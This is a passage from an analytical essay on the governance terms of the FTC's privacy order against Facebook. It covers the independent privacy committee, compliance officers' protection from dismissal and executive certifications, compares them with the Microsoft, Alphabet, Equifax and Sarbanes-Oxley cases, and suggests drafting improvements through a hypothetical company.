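The protection can weaken without anyone amending it. When Meta buys back ordinary Class A shares, the founder's ten-vote shares carry a larger portion of the votes. Meta had about 2,196 million Class A shares in April 2026. If that number fell to about 1,705 million and Zuckerberg kept all his shares, he would have two-thirds of the votes, and the rule would no longer restrain him. A drafter could avoid this by requiring approval from a majority of the shares that the founder does not control.

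The more immediate difficulty is proving motive. Shareholders do not have to give reasons for their votes, and a founder with a good lawyer will not say that he is punishing a director for work on the privacy committee. He might say that the board needs someone who knows more about chips, which could be partly true. The word "solely" makes the first situation hard to prove whenever he had mixed reasons, and the second requires proof that he meant to evade the rule.

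The amendment also protects only a member's seat on the board. If the nominating committee recommends it, the board can remove a director from the privacy committee by an ordinary vote, without shareholder approval, and keep that director on the board.

### Whether the founder can decline to re-elect a member

Meta's chief executive can end a director's service without triggering the two-thirds rule for removing directors. Meta's directors serve one-year terms, and under company law a director who is not chosen again at the end of a term has not been "removed".

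The nominating committee is the main obstacle for Zuckerberg, who cannot make the board drop a member from its list of candidates if the nominators want that member back. But the nominators are also up for election every year, the amendment does not protect them, and Zuckerberg's votes decide whether they stay on the board. The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, recalculated the 2026 votes without Zuckerberg's shares and found that Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, had only 56.3% support, against 96.8% for John Arnold, another director. With Zuckerberg's votes, Alford would have won even if every outside shareholder had opposed her.

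If the nominators did stand by a member he disliked, Zuckerberg could propose a rival candidate, since the order limits whom the board may nominate but does not stop a shareholder from nominating someone. He would probably need a rival to remove the member. Under Delaware's default rule the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed director can survive a large protest vote, and a director stays in office until a successor is elected. Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes would be enough to elect the rival.

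The FTC could complain that this defeats the purpose of the order, but courts tend to enforce a decree as worded, and the wording here concerns removal. Zuckerberg made no promise in the order about how he would vote his shares. The order gives duties to the "Principal Executive Officer", defined as Zuckerberg "acting solely in his official capacity", which would help him argue that he voted as an owner.

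The chief executive would face a public contest, and he still could not choose the replacement on the privacy committee without the nominators. These obstacles may well deter him in an ordinary year, but they are a weaker safeguard than the judge implied by describing members with "significant removal protections."

### What the committee hears and what it decides

The order does more to keep the committee informed. The committee must hold at least four regular meetings a year. Each quarter, managers must brief it on the state of the privacy programme, Facebook's compliance with the order, and material risks, including old ones they have not fixed. Once a year, they must go through the whole programme with it.

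The committee also meets the outside assessor every quarter and must hold part of each meeting without management. After each two-year assessment, the directors and the assessor meet privately again to discuss "any problems or difficulties with management". Managers must then bring the committee a plan to fix what the assessor found.

The assessor also has some protection from the company. Facebook selects the assessor, but both the committee and the FTC must approve the selection, and Facebook cannot dismiss the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on what managers say, and must explain why the evidence for each finding is sufficient. Under the earlier 2012 order, assessments had looked clean for years during the alleged violations.

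Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and write a fuller statement for the riskier ones. Each quarter the compliance officers send a summary, with all the statements and a list of the decisions, to the chief executive and the assessor, but the order does not require them to send it to the committee. The assessor gets the statements at least 21 days before the committee meets and can raise any of them there, so the directors' knowledge of a particular product may depend on what the assessor thinks worth mentioning. If the drafters wanted to spare part-time directors a very large number of documents, they could have given the committee the summary and a right to ask for the rest.

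The committee is entitled to be told about much more than it can decide. The company needs its approval to appoint or dismiss the assessor and the compliance officers. The committee cannot block or delay a product, or order changes to one. Facebook's staff decide whether a product passes the company's privacy review. The order also does not give the committee a budget, staff, or an express right to hire its own lawyers and engineers, though the board could grant these in the committee's charter.

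Chopra tested the order against Facebook's plan at the time to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook would have to describe what data the services would share, list the risks, and record the safeguards it had rejected and why. It would not have to ask users for consent or reduce the risks to any particular level. The committee could learn of the plan, question it, and object, but Facebook could still go ahead.

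Under the order, Facebook could amend an existing committee's charter to give it the job, instead of creating a committee devoted to privacy. In June 2025 Meta disbanded its privacy and product compliance committee and moved the work to a new audit and privacy committee. The new committee also oversees the company's accounts, tax, internal audit, cybersecurity, generative AI and the wellbeing of young users. The old committee met three times in 2025 and the new one met five times, which is enough meetings to satisfy the order, but it is harder to tell how much of each meeting goes to privacy. Combining the two roles may also help privacy oversight, because an audit committee has established ways of questioning managers and dealing with outside reviewers.

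### The argument among the commissioners

Chairman Joseph Simons and commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, who formed the majority, thought Mark Zuckerberg had too much say over privacy at Facebook. The FTC's announcement described the committee as "removing unfettered control" by Zuckerberg over decisions affecting users' privacy. The committee was one of several overlapping safeguards, along with compliance officers, the assessor, and certificates signed by Zuckerberg himself. Simons said the aim was "to change Facebook's entire privacy culture" and make violations less likely.

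On this view, the committee can be useful without a veto. Facebook kept sharing friends' data for years after it had promised to stop. A repeat would be harder if managers had to report unresolved risks every quarter to outside directors, who could ask the assessor in private whether the report was true. The majority could also compare the settlement with the likely result of a trial. The government seems to have accepted that it would probably not have won a larger penalty in court, and the judge saw no reason to doubt that. Winning a board committee over Facebook's objections would have been even less certain.

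Chopra thought regulators should consider governance terms for repeat offenders, because repeated lawbreaking means that leaders either approved of it or failed to control it. He asked where Facebook's audit committee had been during the violations. But he objected that this settlement "ratifies Facebook's governance structure instead of changing it". Zuckerberg could in effect pick the nominators or vote them out, and the new committee's members could not veto management's decisions and owed their duties to shareholders rather than users. Chopra expected the two-thirds rule to matter little, since Zuckerberg would not need to remove directors who could not restrain him.

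Chopra disagreed with the order as a whole. He wanted limits on what Facebook could collect and share, and he thought the FTC could have sought them by reopening the 2012 order in its own proceedings. Without such limits, he argued, the committee could only check that Facebook had completed its paperwork. He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter also voted against the settlement.

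Chopra is right about product decisions, because nothing in the order lets the committee stop one. But "virtually powerless" is a slight overstatement, because the committee can veto the dismissal of the people who inform it, which is a matter managers care about. His point about duties is weaker when the issue is compliance with the order. Delaware directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, however profitable that would be, so a member who insists on compliance is doing the job that shareholders are entitled to. Chopra's point is stronger when a product is lawful and profitable but bad for users, because the member cannot stop it and has no clear duty to try.

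The majority's case depends on the claim that executives decide differently when independent directors will hear about their decisions. The text of the order is not enough to show whether this is true.

### Committees at Microsoft and Alphabet

Microsoft had a court-ordered committee long before Facebook did. The federal government and about half of the states involved settled their antitrust case against the company in 2001, but nine states and the District of Columbia sought stronger remedies. In November 2002 a federal judge rejected most of their requests but ordered Microsoft to set up a compliance committee of at least three directors, none of them present or former employees. The committee chose a compliance officer, who reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

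The ban on former employees is cruder than Facebook's definition of independence, but a court can apply it without relying on anyone's opinion. The committee's members also had definite rules of conduct to check, such as a ban on retaliating against computer makers that supported rival software. Chopra found no such definite rules at Facebook. For technical questions, the federal settlement created a separate panel of outside software experts, paid by Microsoft, who could examine its source code and interview its staff. Microsoft also had no controlling shareholder. Bill Gates, its chairman, and Steve Ballmer, its chief executive, held far less than half of the votes, so the judge had less reason to worry about who elected the directors.

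The case also helps a government lawyer who expects a company to argue that only a settlement can produce a board committee, because a judge ordered this one after a contested hearing on remedies. The example is weaker than it may appear, though, because Microsoft had already accepted most of the surrounding conduct rules.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reached its settlement in 2025 with shareholders rather than a government. Pension funds had sued its executives and directors on the company's behalf, claiming that they had exposed the company to antitrust liability. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to create a board committee solely for risk and compliance, taking over that work from its audit committee. At about the same time, Meta was moving privacy oversight in the opposite direction. Alphabet also agreed to set up a committee of senior vice presidents reporting to the chief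 executive, and another that brings product managers together with compliance staff.

Alphabet reportedly promised to spend at least $500 million on compliance over ten years, or $50 million a year. That is a lot for a compliance department, but only about 0.014% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The money addresses a weakness in Facebook's order, which created a committee without funding it. But a budget does not make anyone independent if the chief executive controls how it is spent. The two committees of managers are probably better placed than any outside director to catch a problem while engineers can still fix it easily, but they are also the easiest for the chief executive to overrule. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes, so its board committee has the same weakness as Meta's when directors are elected.

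### Choices for the drafter

Suppose that the FTC now wants a data committee at Larkfield, whose founder is chief executive and holds 58% of the votes. The FTC must first decide who may serve. A clause could require at least three directors, none of whom has worked for Larkfield, the founder or the founder's charities in the past five years. This would exclude some good people, but a judge could check from a CV whether a director qualifies. The FTC could also ask for a right to object to a candidate within thirty days. Larkfield may resist that as government control of its board. A right to object only to candidates who fail the written test would be easier to obtain.

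The removal clause should cover every way a member can leave: a shareholder vote, a decision not to renominate, defeat in an election, or a transfer off the committee. The simplest fix is for the founder to promise personally to vote for the nominators' candidates. A more durable fix uses the certificate of incorporation, which under Delaware law can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. If Meta's Class A shareholders alone elected the privacy members, Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares would not count, and he holds only about 0.03% of the Class A shares. Outside shareholders might choose directors who care more about profit than privacy. The founder also has to agree, and he may prefer to pay a larger fine.

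Sharing information burdens the company less, so a drafter can ask for more of it. Larkfield's committee should receive the reviews of sensitive products at the same time as the chief executive, meet the assessor and the compliance officer in private, and be able to question any employee. The committee also needs a small budget to use these rights. Three part-time directors will struggle to assess a 200-page data review unless they can pay an engineer and a lawyer who do not work for Larkfield's management. The order should let the committee hire them without the chief executive's approval.

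The hardest choice is whether the committee should make decisions or only review them. A committee that meets four times a year cannot properly review every change to an app, and if it had to approve them all, it would soon approve whatever managers sent. A drafter can let the committee delay changes, so that Larkfield must wait thirty days and answer the committee's objections in writing before it launches one. Or the drafter can give the committee a veto over a few decisions that are easy to recognise. For example, the settlement could say that "Larkfield may not sell a new category of customer data until a majority of the committee has approved the sale in writing." That would give the directors perhaps two or three decisions a year, and a judge could tell from the date on the approval whether the company had obeyed.

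## Appointing compliance officers and protecting them from dismissal

A committee that meets a few times a year depends on other people to tell it what happens between meetings. At Facebook, those people include the outside assessor and the employees whom the order calls Designated Compliance Officers.

### What the officers do under the 2019 order

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to designate one or more "qualified" employees to coordinate and be responsible for the privacy programme, including its Chief Privacy Officer for Product. The order does not define "qualified". In 2012 the FTC was more specific about the outside assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection.

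Facebook chooses the officers, subject to the committee's "reasonable approval". The committee could surely reject a candidate who knows nothing about privacy, but it would find it harder to justify rejecting a competent candidate who is close to the chief executive.

Facebook can remove an officer only if a majority of the committee votes for it. On a committee of four, three members would have to agree, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against removal. The order lets the committee block a dismissal but not start one, although the FTC announced that officers "can be removed only by that committee". The committee therefore cannot replace a weak officer on its own if managers are content to keep that person.

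The order assigns the officers two specific tasks: delivering a quarterly report on privacy reviews and signing certificates of compliance. The company is responsible for the rest of the programme, which the officers coordinate. Facebook must assess its privacy risks every year, adopt safeguards against the material ones, test those safeguards at least yearly, and train every employee.

Chopra thought that the officers, like the committee, would only check paperwork, because the order gave them no benchmark to enforce, such as collecting less data. That is a little too harsh, because Facebook must have safeguards that "control for" the material risks it finds, and an officer can cite this clause when a team wants to launch with a known risk and no safeguard. But the order does not specify how much control is enough, which is the same weakness that led the court to throw out the LabMD order.

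### One product change, from review to report

Suppose Larkfield has signed an order with the same wording as Facebook's. Its engineers want the app to suggest running partners by comparing users' heart rates.

Before launch, Larkfield must review the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether it is telling users enough and, if necessary, asking for their consent. The order does not specify who does this, so the engineers who built the feature could write the review themselves. If Larkfield launches the feature, it must keep a description of it, a list of the safeguards, and the "decision or recommendation" from the review, such as approval, conditional approval, or rejection. The review can end in a recommendation instead of a decision, and no clause expressly forbids Larkfield from launching a product that its reviewers rejected.

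The order lists health information among its examples of material risk, so Larkfield must also write a longer document, called a Privacy Review Statement. This covers

- what data the feature collects, and how Larkfield will use, keep and share it;
- how Larkfield will tell users, and how they will consent, if at all;
- the risks to users' information;
- the existing safeguards, and whether the feature needs new ones;
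- any other safeguard Larkfield knows of but did not adopt, with the reason.

The last item is probably the most useful. Suppose an engineer proposed comparing heart rates on users' own phones, so that Larkfield would never receive the data, and the product manager refused because it would delay the launch by two months. Larkfield has to record the proposal and the reason for refusing it. If the data later leaks, the FTC can obtain that record, in which the company admits it knew of a safer design. A manager who foresees this may accept the delay.

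Larkfield launches the feature on January 10. The officer's report covers a full quarter, so it cannot be complete until March 31. It contains a summary of the material risks and how Larkfield dealt with them, every statement from the quarter, and a list of every privacy decision. The officer sends it to the chief executive and the assessor. If the committee meets on May 12, the assessor must have the statements by April 21 and the summary by April 28. The assessor may first read about the feature 101 days after the launch, and the directors may first hear of it three weeks after that. The FTC can also ask for the report. In Facebook's case, the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also entitles the Justice Department to a copy.

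In June, a training app that connects to Larkfield's platform breaks Larkfield's terms for outside developers by copying the heart-rate data of 800 users and selling it to an insurer. Because the incident affects at least 500 users, Larkfield must report it to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of confirming it. The report gives the date, causes, types of data, number of users and Larkfield's response so far. Larkfield must update the report every 30 days until it has finished investigating and making repairs. It must also reassess its risks within 30 days of confirming the incident and test its safeguards within 30 days of resolving it.

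The FTC's announcement described this duty too broadly, as covering any incident in which the data of 500 or more users "has been compromised". Under the order, an incident counts only if a third party obtained or used the data in breach of the company's terms. If a Larkfield employee looked up the home addresses of 800 runners, the clause would probably not apply. The 30 days also start when the company confirms the incident, not when it first suspects one, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. A drafter can close both gaps by covering all unauthorised access and starting the 30 days at the first reasonable suspicion.

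### The "named employee" of 2011 and 2012

Earlier FTC orders required much less. In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail that made some users' private information public. According to the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), the proposed order's only personnel requirement was that Google designate one or more employees to coordinate and be responsible for its privacy programme. The FTC made the order final in October 2011 without changing it, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011). The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) for Facebook used almost the same wording. Both orders left the company free to appoint a junior employee and to replace that person at any time without anyone's approval.

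Naming a compliance officer has some value, because an investigator needs someone to question and an engineer with a worry needs to know whom to call. Facebook wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that the new terms make privacy "everyone's responsibility". That is a reasonable aim for staff training, but it doesn't give the investigator or the engineer a person to contact.

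The weaker model has a poor record. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* recounts that the FTC brought its second case against Google less than 12 months after the first. The second case concerned what Google had told Safari users about tracking, and Google paid $22.5 million. In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook's privacy programme, which the named employee was responsible for, was inadequate. A protected officer might have missed or tolerated the same problems, so these cases do not prove that protection would have prevented them.

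The argument for protection is that it makes officers more willing to object. Suppose Larkfield's officer earns $300,000 a year and thinks objecting to the chief executive's favourite feature carries a one-in-five risk of dismissal, which would cost a year's pay. Each objection then has an expected cost of $60,000. If the committee would refuse three out of four such dismissals, the expected cost falls to $15,000. It also becomes harder to dismiss the officer quietly, because the chief executive has to give the directors a reason and the officer can give them a different one.

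But the protection works only for an officer who wants to object, and Larkfield's founder may have nominated one who does not.

### Whom the officer should report to

Facebook's order protects its compliance officers from dismissal, but it does not specify whom they report to or give them a right to meet the committee. The Modern Nuclear officer has access to the board but no protection from dismissal. A drafter can ask for both.

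Many companies have put compliance under the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The Global Legal Post describes a study in which 41% of respondents reported to the general counsel, a declining share. In the same study, general counsel who also served as chief compliance officers ran more effective programmes than independent compliance officers. This may be because general counsel tend to be senior and are hard for other executives to ignore. According to the study, however, someone with both jobs is on a "slippery slope" between defending the company and dealing with its misconduct.

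Most compliance officers dislike reporting to the company's lawyers. In a survey by the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics (2013), 80% of respondents opposed it, chiefly because of the conflict of interest. Their answers may partly reflect a reluctance to rank lower in the company. But Seton Hall Law raises a similar concern in a white paper on life-science companies, arguing that the general counsel's first duty is to defend the client and that the roles of general counsel and compliance officer are becoming more distinct.

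A more practical objection comes from Facebook's order, which requires the company to give the assessor all relevant material "for which there is no reasonable claim of privilege". Communications with a lawyer for legal advice are privileged, so Larkfield can try to withhold its reviewers' frankest memos as legal advice if they work for the general counsel. The drafter should keep the reviews out of the legal department or have Larkfield agree not to claim privilege over them.

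An officer who reports to the chief executive has access to the person who can change a product fastest, but the chief executive may also be pushing to launch it. Directors have less at stake in a launch but also have little time. Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020) examine this constraint in their study of boards and compliance. In a common compromise, the chief executive supervises the officer's daily work while the committee controls appointment, pay and dismissal.

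### What the research shows

The most encouraging evidence comes from banks. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied up to 372 US banks during the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board performed better. But cautious banks may have been more likely to choose that reporting line, so it may not explain their better performance. The study also measured financial performance rather than compliance with the law.

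An executive quoted in *Reporting for duty*, a trade article from the financial crisis, thought a risk officer's rank and influence mattered more than whom the officer reported to. The article gives the example of Goldman Sachs, whose head of risk reported to the finance chief. Goldman had written down $3 billion on subprime mortgages, considerably less than most of its rivals.

Giving compliance officers a higher rank may not help either. *To control or to compromise?* reports that companies with higher-ranked chief compliance officers were more likely to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Its explanation is that a prominent officer can give cover to a more aggressive company. There are at least two other explanations. Companies that do business in corrupt markets have more reason to promote their compliance chief, and a powerful officer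 may uncover bribery that a weak one would miss, which would raise the number of known violations.

None of these studies tests the effect of protecting compliance officers from dismissal. *Board Compliance* (2018), an earlier draft of the study by Armour and colleagues, noted that "very little empirical literature exists" on what boards do about compliance. An agency lawyer who asks for this protection therefore has a plausible theory and some suggestive results from banking, but should not tell a judge that research has settled the question.

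### Time, money and the power to stop a launch

A compliance officer who also runs products would be reviewing their own launches, though they would also know how the app works, hear about changes early, and have the engineers' respect. The FTC required one of Facebook's compliance officers to be the Chief Privacy Officer for Product, which places an officer close to the engineers, but it did not bar the officers from running products. Since a full-time officer may seem excessive at a company of Larkfield's size, a sensible compromise is to let the officer do other work, such as security, but not manage a product or earn a bonus that depends on one.

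The officer also needs staff. If Larkfield makes 400 changes a year that need a review, and each review takes two working days, the reviews alone require 800 working days, or between three and four full-time staff. An officer without a team could only sign what the product managers had written. Facebook's order does not guarantee the officers any staff or budget. A drafter could let the committee approve the officer's budget each year and require the chief executive to explain any cuts in writing.

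It is harder to decide whether the officer should be able to block a launch. If managers can freely overrule the officer, they will sometimes do so when the advice matters most. But an officer with a veto gets blamed for every harmful launch and seldom gets credit for a good one, so refusing becomes the safe choice. Product managers would then describe large changes as small ones to avoid the review. Larkfield's order could instead let the officer hold a launch for 14 days. The chief executive would keep the final decision, but could end the hold early only by sending written reasons to the directors on the committee.

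### Emptying the post without a dismissal

A company that cannot dismiss its compliance officer can still make the officer ineffective by withholding support or authority. Peter Driscoll, who led examinations of financial firms at the Securities and Exchange Commission, said his staff noticed when firms hired a compliance chief to "check the box" and then gave that person no support. Corporate Compliance Insights also quotes his warning about officers placed too low to change anything. Facebook's order protects an officer only from removal "from such position", so the drafter has to address other problems, such as lack of support or seniority, separately.

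| What the company does | What Facebook's order provides | Clause to add |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the officer's pay or bonus | No rule on officers' pay | The committee sets the officer's pay, and no part of it depends on revenue or user growth |
| Stops inviting the officer to meetings or sharing plans | A right to information for the assessor, but not for the officer | The officer may see any product plan, question any employee, and meet the committee alone each quarter |
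| Moves the reviews to another team or to software | A copy of the written programme for the committee once a year | The company needs the committee's written consent to move, shrink or automate the review team |
| Leaves the post empty | No deadline for a replacement | The company names an acting officer within 10 days and a permanent one within 90 |

The clause on pay should cover shares as well as salary. Technology companies often pay senior staff largely in shares, and an officer with a large holding loses money when a delay lowers the share price. Larkfield could therefore pay its officer mostly in cash.

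Reorganisation is the easiest of these moves to defend, because companies often reorganise for good reasons. Facebook must notify the FTC within 14 days of certain changes in corporate structure, but the clause's examples are mergers, sales and new subsidiaries, so moving forty reviewers to a different vice president would probably not count. Managers should mention such a move in their quarterly briefing to the committee, though the move may be complete by then. The issue became practical when Meta began to automate many of its reviews. An officer who loses influence this way can still talk to the FTC, because Facebook must let it interview any employee who agrees.

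A vacancy can also begin with a resignation, as at Twitter in 2022, and the committee has no vote on that. An officer whose work has become impossible may resign without saying so. The order should therefore require the committee to interview every departing officer without managers present. It also needs to give the people who could end a long vacancy a reason to do so. If Larkfield has no permanent officer after 90 days, the order could bar it from launching any product that needs a Privacy Review Statement until it fills the post. Product managers would then have their own reason to press the chief executive to appoint someone.

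## Making executives certify compliance in their own names

A chief executive who doesn't want to hear about a problem can avoid meeting with the compliance officer. The FTC tried to make this harder at Facebook by requiring Mark Zuckerberg to sign regular certificates about the company's compliance.

### What Zuckerberg and the officers sign

Under the FTC's order, each quarterly certificate states that Facebook has maintained a privacy programme that complies with the order "in all material respects", and that it has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material noncompliance with the programme requirements that it knows of. A yearly certificate makes similar statements about the whole order, including rules outside the programme, such as the ban on using security phone numbers for advertising.

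Zuckerberg and the designated compliance officers sign both certificates on behalf of Facebook. They must do so within 45 days of the end of the quarter, or by the privacy committee's meeting about that quarter if it comes sooner. The duty began only after the order's first anniversary, although Facebook wrote in April 2020 that its leaders "will now certify" compliance. The first certificate was not due until the second half of 2021, about two years after the FTC announced the settlement.

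The exception for corrected problems is generous. Suppose Facebook discovers in February that an app is getting data it should not receive, and cuts the app off in March. In May, Zuckerberg can truthfully sign the statement about what Facebook is aware of without mentioning the app. The statement about the programme has no such exception, so a serious enough lapse could still make it false.

The order also limits what the signers may rely on. Zuckerberg "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" his personal knowledge, written assurances (called sub-certifications) from the staff who run the programme, the summaries of the quarter's privacy reviews, and any material issues in the incident reports. For the yearly certificate he also reviews the written privacy programme. The officers have a similar list of sources.

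The word "solely" protects the signers, because Zuckerberg does not have to question anyone, test anything or read the assessor's findings, although anything he does learn becomes personal knowledge. The yearly certificate covers the whole order, but the sub-certifications behind it cover only the privacy programme, so if an engineer used security phone numbers for advertising, nobody lower down would have had to certify that this had not happened.

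### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The FTC announced that "any false certification" would bring individual civil and criminal penalties, but it did not name a statute. The claim is too broad, because an honest mistake in such a certification is not a federal crime.

The most obvious criminal statute for prosecuting a false certification is section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which punishes false statements to federal agencies with up to five years in prison. A prosecutor would have to prove that the certificate was false, that the falsehood could have influenced the FTC, and that the signer acted "knowingly and willfully". Since 2014, the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" means the signer knew making the statement was unlawful. Signing on behalf of Facebook would not be a defence for someone who knowingly lied.

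Proving the certificate false could be as hard as proving what the signer knew. Experts can disagree about whether a privacy programme complies "in all material respects", just as they could have disagreed about LabMD's security, and a signer with a defensible opinion has not lied. It would be much easier to disprove a statement that every product launched that quarter had a privacy review first.

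Section 1519, which covers falsified records, allows up to twenty years in prison, but the prosecutor must also prove an intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter. A perjury charge is probably unavailable because the order does not require Facebook to swear to the certificates under penalty of perjury, although it requires this for several other documents, including a compliance report due after 180 days. If the FTC doubts a certificate, it can require Facebook to submit a sworn report within 14 days.

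A signer cannot always escape liability by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That was a patent case, but the Court took the test from criminal law. Zuckerberg would have a good answer, however, because he read exactly what the order told him to rely on.

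Civil penalties do not require proof of a lie, but they are small for someone of Zuckerberg's wealth. In 2019, Chopra put the maximum at $42,530 per violation. Five false certificates in a year would cost at most $212,650 if each counted as one violation. If a court counted each day that a false certificate went uncorrected as a separate violation, one certificate could cost about $15.5 million over a year.

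The FTC would also have to show that Zuckerberg was personally responsible, since the order places the duty to certify on Facebook. Chopra cited court decisions that require a company's officers to take "all reasonable steps" to make it comply with an agency order, even if the order does not name them. Under that standard, a chief executive who signed the certification every quarter without asking any questions might be liable for doing too little.

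### One false signature among forty

Suppose Larkfield has 40 product managers, and each signs a quarterly certificate for one product. Five product directors, who are senior employees rather than board members, each collect eight of these certificates and sign one of their own. They send theirs to the compliance officer, who certifies compliance to the chief executive, who then certifies it to the FTC.

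The manager of the sleep-tracking feature has started sending users' sleep data to a mattress company without a privacy review. She knows the change needed one, but certifies that her team completed every required review.

| Signer | Basis for signing | Is the statement true? | Does the signer know it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-tracking manager | Her own work | No | Yes |
| Her product director | Eight managers' certificates | No | No |
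| Compliance officer | Five directors' certificates | No | No |
| Chief executive | The officer's certificate | No, if the lapse is material | No |

The chief executive has told the FTC something untrue without committing a crime. The manager may have committed one, because federal law also punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to make a false statement. She could argue that she thought her form was internal paperwork. Larkfield should therefore state on the form that the company will rely on it in a statement to the government.

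Most false certificates at the bottom of such a chain will probably be mistakes, not lies. If each manager has a 2% chance of getting something wrong in a quarter, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 certificates are correct is:

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

The chief executive would therefore rely on at least one false certificate in more than half of all quarters. Many of the errors would be too minor to matter, but he could not tell which ones.

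Information can also be lost when everyone is honest. The sleep-tracking manager might report the missing review to her director, who might decide it is minor and sign a clean certificate, so the compliance officer would never hear of it.

A drafter can close much of this gap by replacing "solely" with a duty to inquire. Before signing, Larkfield's chief executive would have to meet the compliance officer and the assessor, and the officer's staff would have to check the certificates of four randomly chosen managers against engineering records. Each quarter, the check would have a one-in-ten chance of selecting the sleep-tracking manager. If she signed falsely for a year, the chance of selecting her at least once would be about 34%, which is not high but gives managers a reason to be careful.

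The order should also require managers to list every exception in their own words, including problems they have already fixed, and send the list to the FTC. Directors could add comments but not delete anything. A list of 300 trivial exceptions would be nearly as useless as a clean certificate, so managers should put the ones affecting the most users first.

The certificate should also state its factual basis. Larkfield's chief executive might sign this: "I met the compliance officer on May 4 and the assessor on May 6, and asked about every exception on the attached list. I know of no other violation this quarter, corrected or not." If he never held the meetings, a prosecutor could use his calendar to show that he lied about them, without having to prove what he knew about sleep data. If he did, investigators would know whom to ask about what he heard.

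### The evidence from financial reporting

FTC chairman Joseph Simons compared Facebook's certificates to those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*. Under section 302 of that Act, executives certify that, to their knowledge, a financial report contains no material untruth, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Section 906 requires a separate certificate. Executives who sign it knowing that the report does not comply face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if they do so willfully.

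Chopra thought the comparison with financial certificates was misleading because they refer to a known accounting standard, and nothing similar exists for privacy. He was right that this makes it harder to prove a privacy certificate is false, though accountants also make uncertain judgments, such as estimating how many customers will fail to pay.

Research on whether financial certificates work is mixed. In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent reports. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that share prices hardly responded to whether a company's leaders certified. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that share prices did rise for bank holding companies, perhaps because outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans. These studies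 measured what investors learned from the certificates, not whether signing made executives more careful.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after 2002, companies relied less on accounting estimates to improve their reported earnings and more on real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. Managers seem to have moved to methods that were harder to challenge. Managers at Larkfield might similarly describe a large change as several small ones if only large changes needed a certificate. The study cannot separate the effect of certification from that of the Act's other reforms, such as a new regulator for auditors, or of executives' fear after Enron's collapse.

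Convictions for false certification have been rare. The best-known prosecution concerned HealthSouth, a hospital company with an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. The company's founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge. All five former finance chiefs testified for the prosecution, while Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, a state judge in a shareholder suit found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

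The two results are compatible, because a civil case requires much less proof than a criminal one. But the acquittal shows how a chain of subordinates can protect the person at the top even when several of them testify. Another likely reason there are few convictions is that a prosecutor who can prove the chief executive knew the accounts were false can usually prove securities fraud too, so the certificate adds little to the case.

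Section 304 of the Act applies regardless of what executives knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that this applies even if the executives took no part in the misconduct. An FTC settlement could likewise make the chief executive repay a bonus whenever a certificate proves materially false. At Meta, the settlement would have to set a fixed sum instead, because Zuckerberg takes a $1 salary and no bonus.

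### Certificates from boards and compliance officers

Two days before it announced the Facebook settlement, the FTC announced one with the credit bureau Equifax, whose 2017 data breach had exposed information about some 147 million people. Equifax's board, or one of its committees, must certify each year that the company has complied with the order, including its requirements for information security. This gives directors a reason to question management before certifying, and unlike a compliance officer, the board can dismiss the chief executive. But directors know less than managers about daily operations, and each can assume that a colleague has checked. A prosecutor would also have to prove what each director knew.

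In 2022 the US Justice Department began to require certificates from chief compliance officers as well as chief executives in some corporate criminal cases. One of the first cases was against Glencore, a commodity trader that pleaded guilty to foreign bribery and market manipulation that May. Near the end of the plea agreement's term, Glencore's chief executive and its head of compliance had to certify that the company's compliance programme was reasonably designed to detect and prevent further violations. The form states that the certificate is a material statement under section 1001, so the signers cannot easily argue later that it was unimportant. Facebook's order contains no such sentence, though a drafter could easily add one.

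Kenneth Polite, who ran the department's criminal division, presented the requirement as a way to give compliance officers more influence. Many compliance officers feared they would take the blame for decisions they could not stop. That fear is reasonable if the chief executive can dismiss an officer who will not sign.

Facebook's compliance officers are in a better position, because only the privacy committee can approve their removal. Each certificate needs their signatures as well as Zuckerberg's. If an officer refuses to sign, Facebook cannot send a complete certificate and must fix the problem, persuade the committee to remove the officer, or break the order. Refusing to sign may be the officers' strongest power under the settlement, although they can use it only after the quarter has ended. A drafter could also require any officer who refuses to sign to send written reasons to the committee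 and the FTC within five days.

### Whether the FTC should have named Zuckerberg

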